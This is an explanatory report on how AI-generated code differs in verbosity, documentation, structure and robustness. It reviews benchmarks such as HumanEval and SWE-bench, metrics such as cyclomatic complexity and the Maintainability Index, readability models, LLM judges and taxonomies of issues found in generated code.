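# Non-functional qualities of AI-generated code: verbosity, documentation, structure and robustness

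## What it means for code to pass its tests and still differ in quality

The non-functional qualities of code are its properties other than whether it computes the required result, such as its length, clarity or tolerance of faults. Two programs can give identical answers on every test and still differ in all of these. These differences matter more now that language models write a large share of new software, because people usually judge a model's code by running tests on it. This report covers four of these qualities. Verbosity is the use of more code than the task needs. Documentation is the explanation that accompanies code, mostly in comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Structure is how code is divided into functions, branches and modules, and how much of it repeats. Robustness is how a program behaves when it receives invalid input or when something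 it depends on fails. Speed and security are also non-functional, but they have their own literatures and measuring methods.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far, and writes code by repeating this prediction. A coding agent puts such a model in a loop with tools, so it can read a project's files, edit them, run commands, read the output and try again without a person directing each step.

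### One task, three programs

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the mean of the numbers in a text file with one number per line. The task comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Its three tests check that a file with 2, 4 and 6 gives 4, a file with only 1.5 gives 1.5, and a file with −1 and 1 gives 0. All three files are well formed.

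Version A is about as short as the task allows:

```python
def mean_of_file(path):
    numbers = [float(line) for line in open(path)]
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

If the file is empty, the list is too, so the last line divides by zero and Python stops the program with an error message that points to that line.

Version B does the same work with a helper class:

```python
class MeanCalculator:                        # Class to calculate a mean
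    def __init__(self):                      # Set up the calculator
        self.numbers = []                    # Start with an empty list
    def add_number(self, number):            # Add a number
        self.numbers.append(number)          # Append it to the list
    def calculate_mean(self):                # Calculate the mean
        total = sum(self.numbers)            # Get the total
        count = len(self.numbers)            # Get the count
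        return total / count                 # Divide total by count

def mean_of_file(path):                      # Get the mean of a file
    calculator = MeanCalculator()            # Create the calculator
    with open(path) as file:                 # Open the file
        for line in file:                    # Loop over the lines
            number = float(line)             # Convert to a number
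            calculator.add_number(number)    # Add the number
    mean = calculator.calculate_mean()       # Calculate the mean
    return mean                              # Return the mean
```

Nearly every comment restates its line of code in English. They omit the one thing a newcomer might need to know, that the file must contain at least one number. Both programs crash on an empty file. B is slightly better in one respect, because its `with` statement closes the file promptly even after an error, while A relies on Python's automatic cleanup.

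Version C wraps A in an error handler:

```python
def mean_of_file(path):
    try:
        numbers = [float(line) for line in open(path)]
        return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The handler is defensive code, meaning checks and error handling for conditions that should not normally occur. It lets C keep running when the file is empty, missing, or has a word among the numbers. In each case the caller receives 0, which is also the right answer for the file with −1 and 1, so nobody can tell a true mean of zero from a failure. Handling a fault so that the program continues and nobody learns of it is called error masking. If the mean is used in a monthly report, someone loses a morning to A's crash, while C may cause the report to be published with a wrong figure.

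All three versions pass all three tests but differ in quality. A is short and fragile. B is fragile in the same way, with a comment on every line and a lot of unnecessary code. C doesn't crash on any of these files, but it is arguably the riskiest of the three to depend on.

The boundary between functional correctness and robustness depends partly on the tests. If the person who set the task had added a test with an empty file and required a message explaining the problem, A, B and C would all fail, and the defect would count against functional correctness. In practice, much of what is called robustness is correct behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. But even thorough tests of outputs can't detect verbosity, because a version of A that behaved the same way and was five times as long would get the same results.

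### What pass@k and resolve rate count

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this practice in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because one reference cannot represent all the correct programs for a task. When they scored samples from their model Codex with BLEU, a measure of textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily. They preferred to measure functional correctness, counting a sample as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of code. To do this, they wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

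Scoring code by whether it passes tests is fair to every correct solution because it ignores how each one is written. For the same reason, the score does not show when a correct solution is badly written.

The metric that goes with HumanEval is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes the tests. Simply making k attempts and looking gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

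pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all failures. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Versions A, B and C would each add one to c.

For agents that work on whole projects, the corresponding figure is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks resolved. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, with the change developers made to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the codebase and must produce a patch, a file specifying which lines to change. In every task, at least one test fails before the developers' change and passes after it, and a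 median of 51 further tests check that older behaviour still works. A task counts as resolved if the patch applies cleanly and all of these tests pass. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, gives essentially the same criterion.

The best model in the original SWE-bench paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset. Kadam argues for studying other qualities because once nearly every model passes, the tests no longer show which model's code is better.

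The tests are also an imperfect measure of correctness itself. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to contamination, meaning that models had met the tasks or their solutions in training, and to faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this is partly because developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for a different but valid solution.

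Tests can also pass code that maintainers would reject. The evaluation group METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, though the agents could not revise their work after feedback. The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage to other code and, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors.

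### The four qualities in ISO/IEC 25010

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 gives software engineers a common vocabulary for quality. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides product quality into nine characteristics: maintainability, reliability, security, safety, functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability and flexibility. Studies that count eight follow the 2011 edition, which lacked safety and had usability and portability in place of interaction capability and flexibility. A test suite like HumanEval's checks functional correctness, which is one component of functional suitability, so it addresses part of one characteristic out of nine.

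Two of the others matter most here. One is maintainability, which covers structure. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), defines a maintainable product as one that its intended maintainers can modify "with effectiveness and efficiency". The components of maintainability include modularity (changing one part does not affect the others), analysability (a maintainer can trace a failure or find the part to change) and modifiability (a maintainer can make the change without introducing defects).

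Reliability is the capability to perform specified functions for a specified period without interruptions and failures. Robustness is closest to one component of reliability, fault tolerance, which requires a product to "operate as intended despite the presence of hardware or software faults". Version C keeps running when the file is missing, but it returns 0, which nobody intended, so it is not fault tolerant by this definition.

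The list does not include readability, verbosity or comment density (the share of lines that are comments). Kadam places readability under maintainability, through analysability and modifiability, and most researchers treat readability and maintainability as closely related. Two entries sound relevant to verbosity and comments but do not cover them. "Functional appropriateness" excludes unnecessary steps in completing a task with the product, not unnecessary code, and "self-descriptiveness" concerns on-screen information for the user, not source comments.

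The standard therefore covers verbosity and documentation only indirectly, through features that bear on a characteristic. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the number of lines of code as an example of a property inherent in the software, and it ties quality to "a particular context of use". Anyone who counts by the same rule will find that B has 17 lines of code and A has 3, but judging B too long depends on what the task requires. If a dozen other parts of the program had to collect numbers one at a time and average them later, the helper class might be the right design at the same length.

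Similarly, B is heavily commented, but whether it is well documented depends on whether readers can find the information they need. Even its comment density depends on how a tool counts comments. Every line of code in B has a comment, so a tool that counts any line containing a comment would report a density of 100%, while one that counts only lines containing only a comment would report zero.

Measures of source code can cover only part of the model. *Analyzing LLM-Generated Code According to Four ISO/IEC 5055:2021 Categories* (2025) uses a companion standard with four categories: maintainability, reliability, performance efficiency and security. Kadam's review also drops reliability, on the grounds that it can rarely be measured in tasks confined to a single function or project.

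### What developers want and what researchers measure

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, compared the research literature with the concerns of people in industry. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2022 to 2025 and kept 109 papers on the non-functional quality of generated code. They sorted the qualities studied using ISO/IEC 25010 as a guide, then held two online workshops with 15 participants from seven organisations.

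| Quality | Share of the literature | Standing in the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 33.6% | important, but behind maintainability |
| Performance efficiency | 23.3% | important, but behind maintainability |
| Maintainability | 17.2% | the primary concern |
| Readability | 12.9% | often raised, and tied to maintainability |
| Reliability | 5.2% | hard to judge from isolated code |
| Modularity | 1.7% | no separate ranking |
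| Other | 6.0% | mixed |

Participants treated functional correctness as a precondition. Their worry about maintainability was strongest for large codebases, some with components 10 to 15 years old. One organisation reported that small fragments of generated code were generally acceptable, but larger and more complex systems were hard to read and maintain. Participants also feared that generated code would make technical debt build up faster. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts create for whoever changes the code later. Developers reduce this debt by refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. Cutting B down to a plain function would be refactoring, and the three tests would pass before and after.

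Sun and colleagues conclude that academic and industrial priorities are misaligned, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Three of the 15 participants had co-written the study, most of the organisations belonged to one industry–academic network, and each session opened with a presentation of the literature review. The priorities come from the researchers' notes on an open discussion, with no vote or survey.

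The figures for the literature also depend on how the papers are classified. A paper could fall under several headings, and the shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of classifications, not of papers. The standard includes modularity in maintainability, and Kadam includes readability. Grouped this way, the three make up 31.8%, almost level with security.

So researchers have studied maintainability often, and the complaint is more convincing when applied to how they measure it. Most of the studies run static analysers, tools that inspect code without executing it and report rule violations, and workshop participants doubted that existing metrics reflect the effort of real maintenance. Sun and colleagues suspect that the availability of such tools has influenced which topics researchers choose, which would also help explain why reliability gets so little attention. A tool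 can flag the `except Exception` in version C from the text alone, but whether returning 0 does any harm depends on how the rest of the system uses the number.

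## Metrics of size, complexity and maintainability

Most of the metrics that participants in Sun and colleagues' workshop distrusted are counts of things in the source text, sometimes combined by a formula. The function below averages the values between zero and a given maximum and is short enough to count by hand.

```python
def mean_in_range(values, top):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
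        if v >= 0:
            if v <= top:
                total += v
                count += 1
    return total / count
```

### Counting lines, branches and tokens

Lines of code (LOC) is the simplest measure of size. Researchers usually leave out blank lines and comments, which gives 9 here. Some instead count logical lines (statements and declarations), so that layout doesn't affect the count.

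Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its decision points plus one. The `for` and the two `if`s are decision points, so CC is 4. Nesting depth is the number of control structures around the most deeply nested line, here 3. Merging the two conditions into `if v >= 0 and v <= top` reduces the depth to 2, but CC stays at 4 in tools that count `and` as a decision.

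Halstead's metrics ignore lines and treat code as a string of tokens. Keywords, symbols and punctuation are operators, while names and literal values are operands. Four counts are needed: the distinct operators (n1), the distinct operands (n2), and the total occurrences of each (N1 and N2). The function has 14 distinct operators used 20 times and 8 distinct operands used 19 times. Its volume is

V = (N1 + N2) log2(n1 + n2) = 39 × log2(22) ≈ 173.9

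Picking one symbol from a vocabulary of 22 takes log2(22) bits, so volume is the number of bits needed to write the function down symbol by symbol. Halstead's difficulty is

D = (n1/2)(N2/n2) = 7 × 19/8 ≈ 16.6

which rises when a function uses many kinds of operator or keeps returning to the same operands. The results depend on the counting rule. A tool that treats a pair of brackets as one operator gets a volume of 166.9 for the same text.

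SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity, a newer metric, in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand, and made it a default measure in its static analysers. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises it in three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a condition or a sequence of logical operators, adds one. A control structure inside another adds one more for each level of nesting. In the example, the loop adds 1, the outer `if` adds 2 and the inner `if` adds 3, for a total of 6. Merging the conditions with `and` reduces the total to 4 but leaves CC unchanged. The two metrics also differ on flat code with many branches. In the paper's example, a `switch` statement with three branches adds three to CC and one to Cognitive Complexity.

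None of these metrics depends on what the names mean. Renaming `total` to `q` and `count` to `zz` throughout the function would make it harder to read but leave every metric unchanged.

### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index (MI) combines three of these counts into one score. In the form that runs from 0 to 100, it is

MI = 100 (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC) / 171

where ln is the natural logarithm and any negative result becomes 0. Higher scores are supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. For the function above, the formula gives 63.0.

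A Python programmer might write the same function like this:

```python
def mean_in_range(values, top):
    kept = [v for v in values if 0 <= v <= top]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

This version has 3 lines, a volume of 147.2 and a CC of 3, counting the `for` and the `if` inside the brackets. Its MI is 74.0, a gain of 11 points, 10.4 of them from the line count alone. Many readers would agree that it is better. But if an automatic formatter spreads the middle line over four lines, the function has 6 lines and its MI drops by 6.6 points, although no token has changed.

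The coefficients explain this, since halving the number of lines always adds 6.6 points, whether from 400 to 200 or from 4 to 2. Halving the volume adds 2.1. Removing a decision point adds only 0.13, so it takes about seven fewer branches to gain one point. MI therefore mostly measures length, and branching has only a small effect. This makes it less surprising that MI and cyclomatic complexity pointed in opposite directions in the MaintainCoder experiments, as Kadam notes.

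### How length alone produces a gap

A size confound is an apparent difference in quality that arises only because one sample of code is longer. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) pairs human-written Python functions with ones that models generated from the same descriptions, and its reported means show how large a size confound can be.

| | Human code | Generated code | Points of the MI gap |
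|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12.76 | 6.56 | 6.3 |
| Halstead volume | 611.4 | 273.75 | 2.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.02 | 2.47 | 0.2 |
| MI computed from these means | 55.8 | 64.8 | 9.0 |

The generated code scores 9 points higher (the three parts add up to 8.9 because of rounding), and about 97% of the gap comes from the generated code having fewer lines and tokens.

The scores in the bottom row are calculated from the average metrics. Improta and colleagues instead scored each function and then averaged the scores, which gave 60.56 for human code and 68.46 for generated code. Their figures are higher because the formula uses logarithms, and a few very long functions raise the average length much more than the average logarithm of length. This effect is stronger for human code, whose lengths vary more, so the gap shrinks to 7.9 points. Improta and colleagues do not treat the gap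 as a finding about quality, because anyone who writes consistently small functions automatically gets a higher MI.

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) has the same problem, since longer functions have more room for branches. Using the means above, human code has about 24 decision points per 100 lines and generated code about 22, so nearly all of the difference in branching disappears. Simple division is not a safe correction either, because dividing CC itself by length reverses the order, giving 32 per 100 lines for human code and 38 for generated code. This happens because CC is the number of decision points plus one, and the added one has a larger effect in a short function.

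Length can also reflect how much a function does. Improta and colleagues think that the generated functions are short partly because they leave out error handling, edge cases and parameter validation. If so, the functions with the higher MI do less. Comparing code written for the same task doesn't solve this, because one solution may cover more cases than the other. Comparing only functions of equal length may instead match a model's answer to a demanding task with a human's answer to an easy one. When Improta and colleagues controlled for size, the complexity metrics indicated little about who wrote the code or how many defects it had.

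### What Cognitive Complexity predicts

A metric that is confounded with length can still be useful if it predicts something that matters to people who work on the code. Cognitive Complexity has the best evidence of this kind. Muñoz Barón and colleagues collected data from ten earlier experiments, in which people tried to understand 427 code snippets and produced about 24,000 evaluations. They computed the Cognitive Complexity of every snippet and correlated it with each measure of understanding. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

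| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Rating of how easy the code is to understand | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness of answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity in a scanner | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

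People took longer over snippets with high Cognitive Complexity and rated them as harder, but they were hardly more likely to misunderstand them. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. That extra time is still a drawback, and Cognitive Complexity correlated with it more strongly than older metrics did. In an earlier experiment by Scalabrino and others, only one of 121 metrics correlated even weakly with time (0.11). The comparison somewhat overstates Cognitive Complexity's advantage, because it sets a pooled result against a single experiment.

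The 0.54 correlation is not adjusted for snippet length, so part of it may reflect longer code taking longer to read. In six of the ten experiments, most of the participants were students, and all of the code predates today's models. The snippets were also simple. Only two experiments included any with a Cognitive Complexity above 15, the point at which SonarSource's analyser reports a function as too complex by default. There is therefore least evidence about the functions that the tool flags, and Muñoz Barón and colleagues could not recommend a threshold. Cutoffs for cyclomatic complexity are often conventions too. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), for example, took its cutoff of 10 from the code analysis tool Radon.

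### Readability models on generated code

Readability models are designed to predict human opinion directly. A researcher asks people to rate snippets, measures features of each snippet, and fits a formula or a neural network to reproduce the ratings. Buse and Weimer started this line of work with 120 students' ratings of 100 Java snippets. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu then predicted the same ratings more accurately with three features: Halstead volume, line count and token entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are. Dorn gathered ratings of 360 snippets from more than 5,000 people. Scalabrino and others built a model with 104 features, including textual ones, and Mi and others trained a neural network. On human-written code, these models correctly classified about 80% to 85% of snippets as readable or unreadable.

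Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, tested four readability models on generated code. They had ChatGPT write Java solutions to programming puzzles, kept 120 that ran and fitted within 50 lines, and asked 390 programmers whether each one was readable. They measured each model's agreement with the programmers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Scalabrino's model scored 0.325. The others were close to chance, with 0.033 for Mi's, −0.036 for Posnett's and −0.038 for Dorn's.

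This apparent collapse came on a test that was hard to pass. After Sergeyuk and colleagues set aside 11 snippets that split the vote, they had 93 readable snippets and only 16 unreadable ones, so the result depended on a few cases. Posnett's model called 118 of the 120 snippets readable, which left almost no variation to correlate with the programmers' ratings. Agreement among the programmers was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement only by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from mixing people with different backgrounds, since *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), a follow-up survey of ten Java developers with similar experience, found significant agreement among them.

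*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) later applied a less strict test to nearly the same snippets. It used Spearman's correlation to compare each model's ranking of 119 generated snippets with the share of programmers who had voted each one readable, which required no cutoff between readable and unreadable. Posnett's model rose to 0.324, close to Scalabrino's 0.342, so its ordering of the snippets held some information even though its cutoff had been wrong for generated code. Dorn's and Mi's models, which had performed well on human code, still failed, at −0.053 and −0.151. Counting logical lines worked better than either model, with a correlation of −0.279, as programmers tended to find longer snippets less readable.

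### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks code. Unlike the formulas above, it can take into account what names and comments mean. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such judges on readability, in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*. They gave ten models 656 snippets that humans had already rated, varied the prompts and settings, and collected over 1.4 million evaluations. Across the ten models, the correlation with human ratings was 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Scalabrino's model, which doesn't use a language model, reached 0.31 in Java.

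The judges were also more lenient than the human raters, rating 65.0% of the snippets readable compared with 43.7%. Judges that saw worked examples or simulated a panel of experts gave higher scores and differed more from the human ratings than judges that simply answered the question. The judges mentioned comments and naming most often when explaining their scores, but the basic prompt had told them to consider both, so this is weak evidence of what they would focus on without that instruction.

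Those figures describe older and mostly small models. Six of the ten had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest was from the GPT-4o generation. The larger models came closer to the human ratings. The result for Python may also be near zero because human raters called only 1.7% of the Python snippets unreadable, which left little variation for even a good judge to predict.

Wang and Barr gave the best simple prompt from this work to two current models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They compared these with the older readability models and with their own new model, BTTF, on six sets of human ratings. One set covers the generated Java from Sergeyuk and colleagues.

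| Method | Average over six datasets | Generated Java only |
|---|---|---|
| Logical line count (sign reversed) | 0.361 | 0.279 |
| Mi's model | 0.284 | −0.151 |
| Dorn's model | 0.416 | −0.053 |
| Scalabrino's model | 0.494 | 0.342 |
| Posnett's model | 0.528 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.537 | 0.604 |
| BTTF (not fitted to the dataset it is tested on) | 0.638 | 0.540 |

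Averaged over the six datasets, Posnett and colleagues' three-feature formula, which is based on human code, nearly matches GPT-6.1, one of the strongest language models. But they fitted the formula on one of those datasets, Buse and Weimer's. Without it, the averages are 0.48 for the formula and 0.60 for GPT-6.1. On generated code, GPT-6.1 has the highest correlation of any method and is well ahead of the older models, so the 2025 figure of 0.25 is out of date as a description of what judges can do. It is harder to say how far the Python result has improved, because Dorn's snippets, on which GPT-6.1 reaches 0.521, include CUDA as well as Python. Human raters find CUDA much less readable, so a judge could get a fair score just by ranking it below the rest.

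Current judges are still uneven. GPT-6.1's correlation ranges from 0.759 on a set of only 17 programs to 0.206 on Buse and Weimer's set. One snippet in Buse and Weimer's set has three statements, and its 121 human raters placed it among the least readable sixth of the collection. GPT-6.1 identified most of the snippet's faults, including its one-letter variable name, unexplained true and false arguments and very long last call, but gave them less weight than people did and scored the snippet 18 out of 20.

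BTTF does better on average with a linear formula of 11 features. Four are traditional measurements, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. Five others are based on surprisal, −log2 p, where p is the probability that a language model gave to the actual next token. The average surprisal over all the tokens in a piece of code is its cross-entropy, the usual measure of naturalness, which is how predictable code is to a statistical language model. Wang and Barr used all six datasets to choose the 11 features, so the lead may be smaller on code outside them.

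A judge's score should also change when the code gets better or worse, and not otherwise. Wang and Barr made 13 kinds of edit to classes from well-maintained open-source projects, each meant to make the code harder to read. GPT-6.1 lowered its score for 95.5% of the changed Java classes and 92.7% of the Python ones. In Java, the share was 99.0% for edits that spoiled the names and 91.1% for edits that removed the comments. Posnett's model, which ignores meaning, lowered its score for only 33.5% of the Java edits. These results are encouraging for judges, but the comments in such projects are presumably useful, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would also mark code down for losing comments that merely restate each line, like those in version B of the mean-of-a-file program.

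*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tested whether language models judge a program's correctness differently when comments are added, variables are renamed or unused functions are inserted, none of which alters what the program does. Adding a comment that read "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more Python programs, both correct and incorrect. It recognised 92.2% of the correct ones, up from 84.7%, but only 51.0% of the incorrect ones, down from 63.1%. Comments that misdescribed the task had a larger effect, reducing the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. Replacing variable names with random letters made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more willing to accept both correct and incorrect Python code, even though the new names were less informative. Asking the models to write test cases before they answered did not remove the effects.

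Moon and colleagues tested correctness, not readability, and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages don't apply to a current readability judge. But the same bias could still affect comparisons of human and generated code. If generated code has more comments or longer names, a judge that reacts to those features may favour it even when they don't make it more readable. Names and comments should affect a readability score, but the effect should depend on whether they help the reader.

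### When simple counts are enough

Simple metrics take less computation than language-model judges. Improta and colleagues measured 787,562 sets of matched functions, while each evaluation by one of Wang and Barr's judges needed an average of 1,083 prompt tokens. Simple metrics are also repeatable. The same tool gives the same CC for the same file every time, whereas in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), between 9.37% and 14.58% of a set of language-model evaluations gave different scores when repeated. Anyone can also trace a count back to the lines that produced it, which is rarely possible with a judge's score.

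Simple metrics can also be compared between authors, as long as the tool and the language stay the same. Improta and colleagues argue that a static analyser's false alarms apply equally to every author and so cancel out of a comparison. The same is true of a tool's peculiar way of counting brackets. Scores are not comparable across languages. Their human-written C has a mean maintainability index of 52.08, against 60.56 for their human-written Python, mainly because C functions are about twice as long, so the gap doesn't show that C programmers care less about maintenance. Using the same tool also doesn't remove the effect of systematic differences between authors, such as the length of their code.

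A metric is easiest to defend when the claim is about what it counts. A line count is a valid measure of whether version B is longer than version A. It is doubtful as evidence that B is harder to maintain, and more doubtful still as part of a composite such as the maintainability index (MI), where readers can't see which component changed. For this reason, Orlanski and colleagues avoided MI and measured redundant code and the concentration of complexity separately, since either can grow without the other. Reporting length beside each metric, for the same tasks in one language, lets readers check for a size confound.

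Simple metrics are also safer for describing code than for improving it, because a model can lower a count without making the code better. Kadam tested a method that feeds a static analyser's warnings back to the model for revision. Compared with the simpler approach of generating several solutions and keeping the best, the method did better only on the analyser's own issue counts, and an LLM judge rated its code lower for every model tested.

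## Taxonomies of style and quality issues

A taxonomy is a list of named kinds of issue, usually arranged as a tree. It records the kind of difference between programs as well as the number, whereas a score shows only how much they differ. If a static analyser gave one warning each to versions B and C of the mean-of-a-file program, their scores would match, although B's problem is clutter and C's is a hidden failure. Knowing the kind of issue also helps in review, because a team that knows its coding agent tends to rewrite functions the project already has can look for that.

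### From cases to categories

Most taxonomies of generated code come from open coding, in which researchers derive labels from the cases they collect instead of using a predefined list. Two or more people label each case separately, measure how well they agree and settle their disagreements. They then merge overlapping labels and group the remaining ones under broader headings.

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these taxonomies, with 87 types of issue. They searched three places for problems that developers themselves had blamed on AI.

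| Source | Collected | Relevant on inspection | New issue types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (recorded changes to a project) | 914 | 230 | 51 |
| Conversations with ChatGPT | 299, with 1,863 exchanges | 453 exchanges | 25 |
| Interviews | 20 | 185 passages | 11 |

The commits came from public GitHub projects between January 2022 and October 2025. Their messages had to mention a correction, a problem, a cause and an AI tool close together, as in "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of the 914 matches, 485 were false positives, such as fixes for bugs that an AI had found rather than caused, and another 199 were duplicates or no longer accessible. The conversations were ones developers had shared on GitHub in which ChatGPT apologised for something. The interviewees were 17 practitioners and three researchers, recruited through personal contacts.

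The first 100 commits produced one new type per 5.9 commits, and the last 614 produced one per 36.1. This slowdown suggests that the list was nearly complete for commits, but the conversations and interviews then added 36 more types, including several about poor tests that people rarely mention in commit messages.

The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

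where Po is the share of cases on which they agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, treat values below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent.

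Tufano's labellers had an agreement score of 0.76 on whether a commit was relevant and 0.70 on whether an exchange was. They agreed less on the type of problem. When both gave a commit at least one label, they chose exactly the same set of labels 40% of the time, and their labels fell under the same top-level heading 65% of the time. Two other people reviewed each disagreement, which improved the published labels, but the counts for the eight top-level headings are still more reliable than those for the 87 types.

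### What developers blame on AI

Functional correctness is the largest category, with 38.8% of the cases. Code that fails to build or run makes up about a quarter, and problems with maintainability and readability make up 11.8%. Most of the rest involve configuration, performance, testing, documentation or user interfaces.

The types are specific enough to act on. Under maintainability, for instance, "duplicated/unneeded code" has 26 cases, and half of the interviewees complained of it. In one conversation, a developer pointed out that ChatGPT had rewritten a display component instead of reusing the one that already existed elsewhere in the project. Other conversations were about code smells, patterns that work but suggest the code will be hard to change. In one, the model shortened a function's long list of parameters when asked, but left the function itself too long.

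Non-functional qualities are spread across several headings. Redundant code is under maintainability, but needless comments are under documentation. Robustness is under functional correctness, where its one type, "inadequate error handling / defensive checks", is separate from "missing edge/corner-case handling". Treating the 11.8% as the total for non-functional problems therefore undercounts them.

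### Labelling every program

Tufano's cases all begin with a complaint, whereas *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) labels every program in a fixed sample to show how common each issue is. The study ran three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the 164 Python tasks of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. It sorted the 492 resulting programs into five categories with 19 subcategories, and a program could have several labels.

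| Category | Share of programs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | 68.5% | the code meets only some of the requirements |
| Performance | 34.2% | a faster algorithm exists |
| Maintainability | 21.1% | an `else` follows a `return` and has no effect |
| Errors | 5.7% | the code uses a library without importing it |
| Readability | 4.7% | a variable named `dict` hides Python's built-in type |

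"Inefficiency" here means anything that lowers quality, including failure, so the taxonomy mixes incorrect programs with working but poorly written ones. Its shares come from small models that often got the task wrong, so they are weak evidence of how correct programs from a current model differ. The tasks also limit which problems the taxonomy can include. When the program is one short function, the model can't ignore a component elsewhere in the project, which was one of the complaints in Tufano's conversations.

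The two labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.846 for categories and 0.735 for subcategories. However, they had worked out the categories together on 40% of the programs before labelling the rest separately. They also started from the same comments on each program, which GPT-4o-mini had written as an LLM judge. They checked these comments and added issues of their own, but a shared starting point can lead two people to notice and miss the same issues.

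### Differences that are not faults

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier taxonomy, records where the style of generated Python functions differs from that of human ones for the same tasks, without treating the differences as faults. The tasks came from real open-source projects, and five models (GPT-4 and four small code models) attempted each one ten times. After merging identical programs, Wang and colleagues had 1,557 that passed the tests. They read these and discarded 286 (18%) that were wrong despite passing.

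The remaining differences fell into 24 types in five groups: formatting, semantics (what names and comments mean), expressions and statements, control flow, and fault tolerance. The most common by far was a preference for different library functions, which appeared in 54% to 73% of samples, depending on the model. In one task, for example, the human called the project's own function to check how a file name began, while the model used Python's built-in `startswith`. A maintainer might care about that if the project's function also did something else, but in many projects nobody would.

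In another example, a human converted a version number such as "3.5.1" into integers in a single line. GPT-4 split the text and stored the parts in a variable, then converted them in a second line, with a comment above each step. Whether GPT-4's version is clearer or just longer depends on the reader, and Wang and colleagues did not treat the human version as the standard.

The three annotators disagreed in 37.6% of cases on average before discussing them. Because each task had a single reference solution, "human style" might have reflected only the habits of the person who wrote it. To test this, two people wrote new solutions to 42 of the tasks, and the comparison with these produced no new types. Wang and colleagues had filtered out 19 programs containing code that contributed nothing, so their taxonomy has no type for redundant code.

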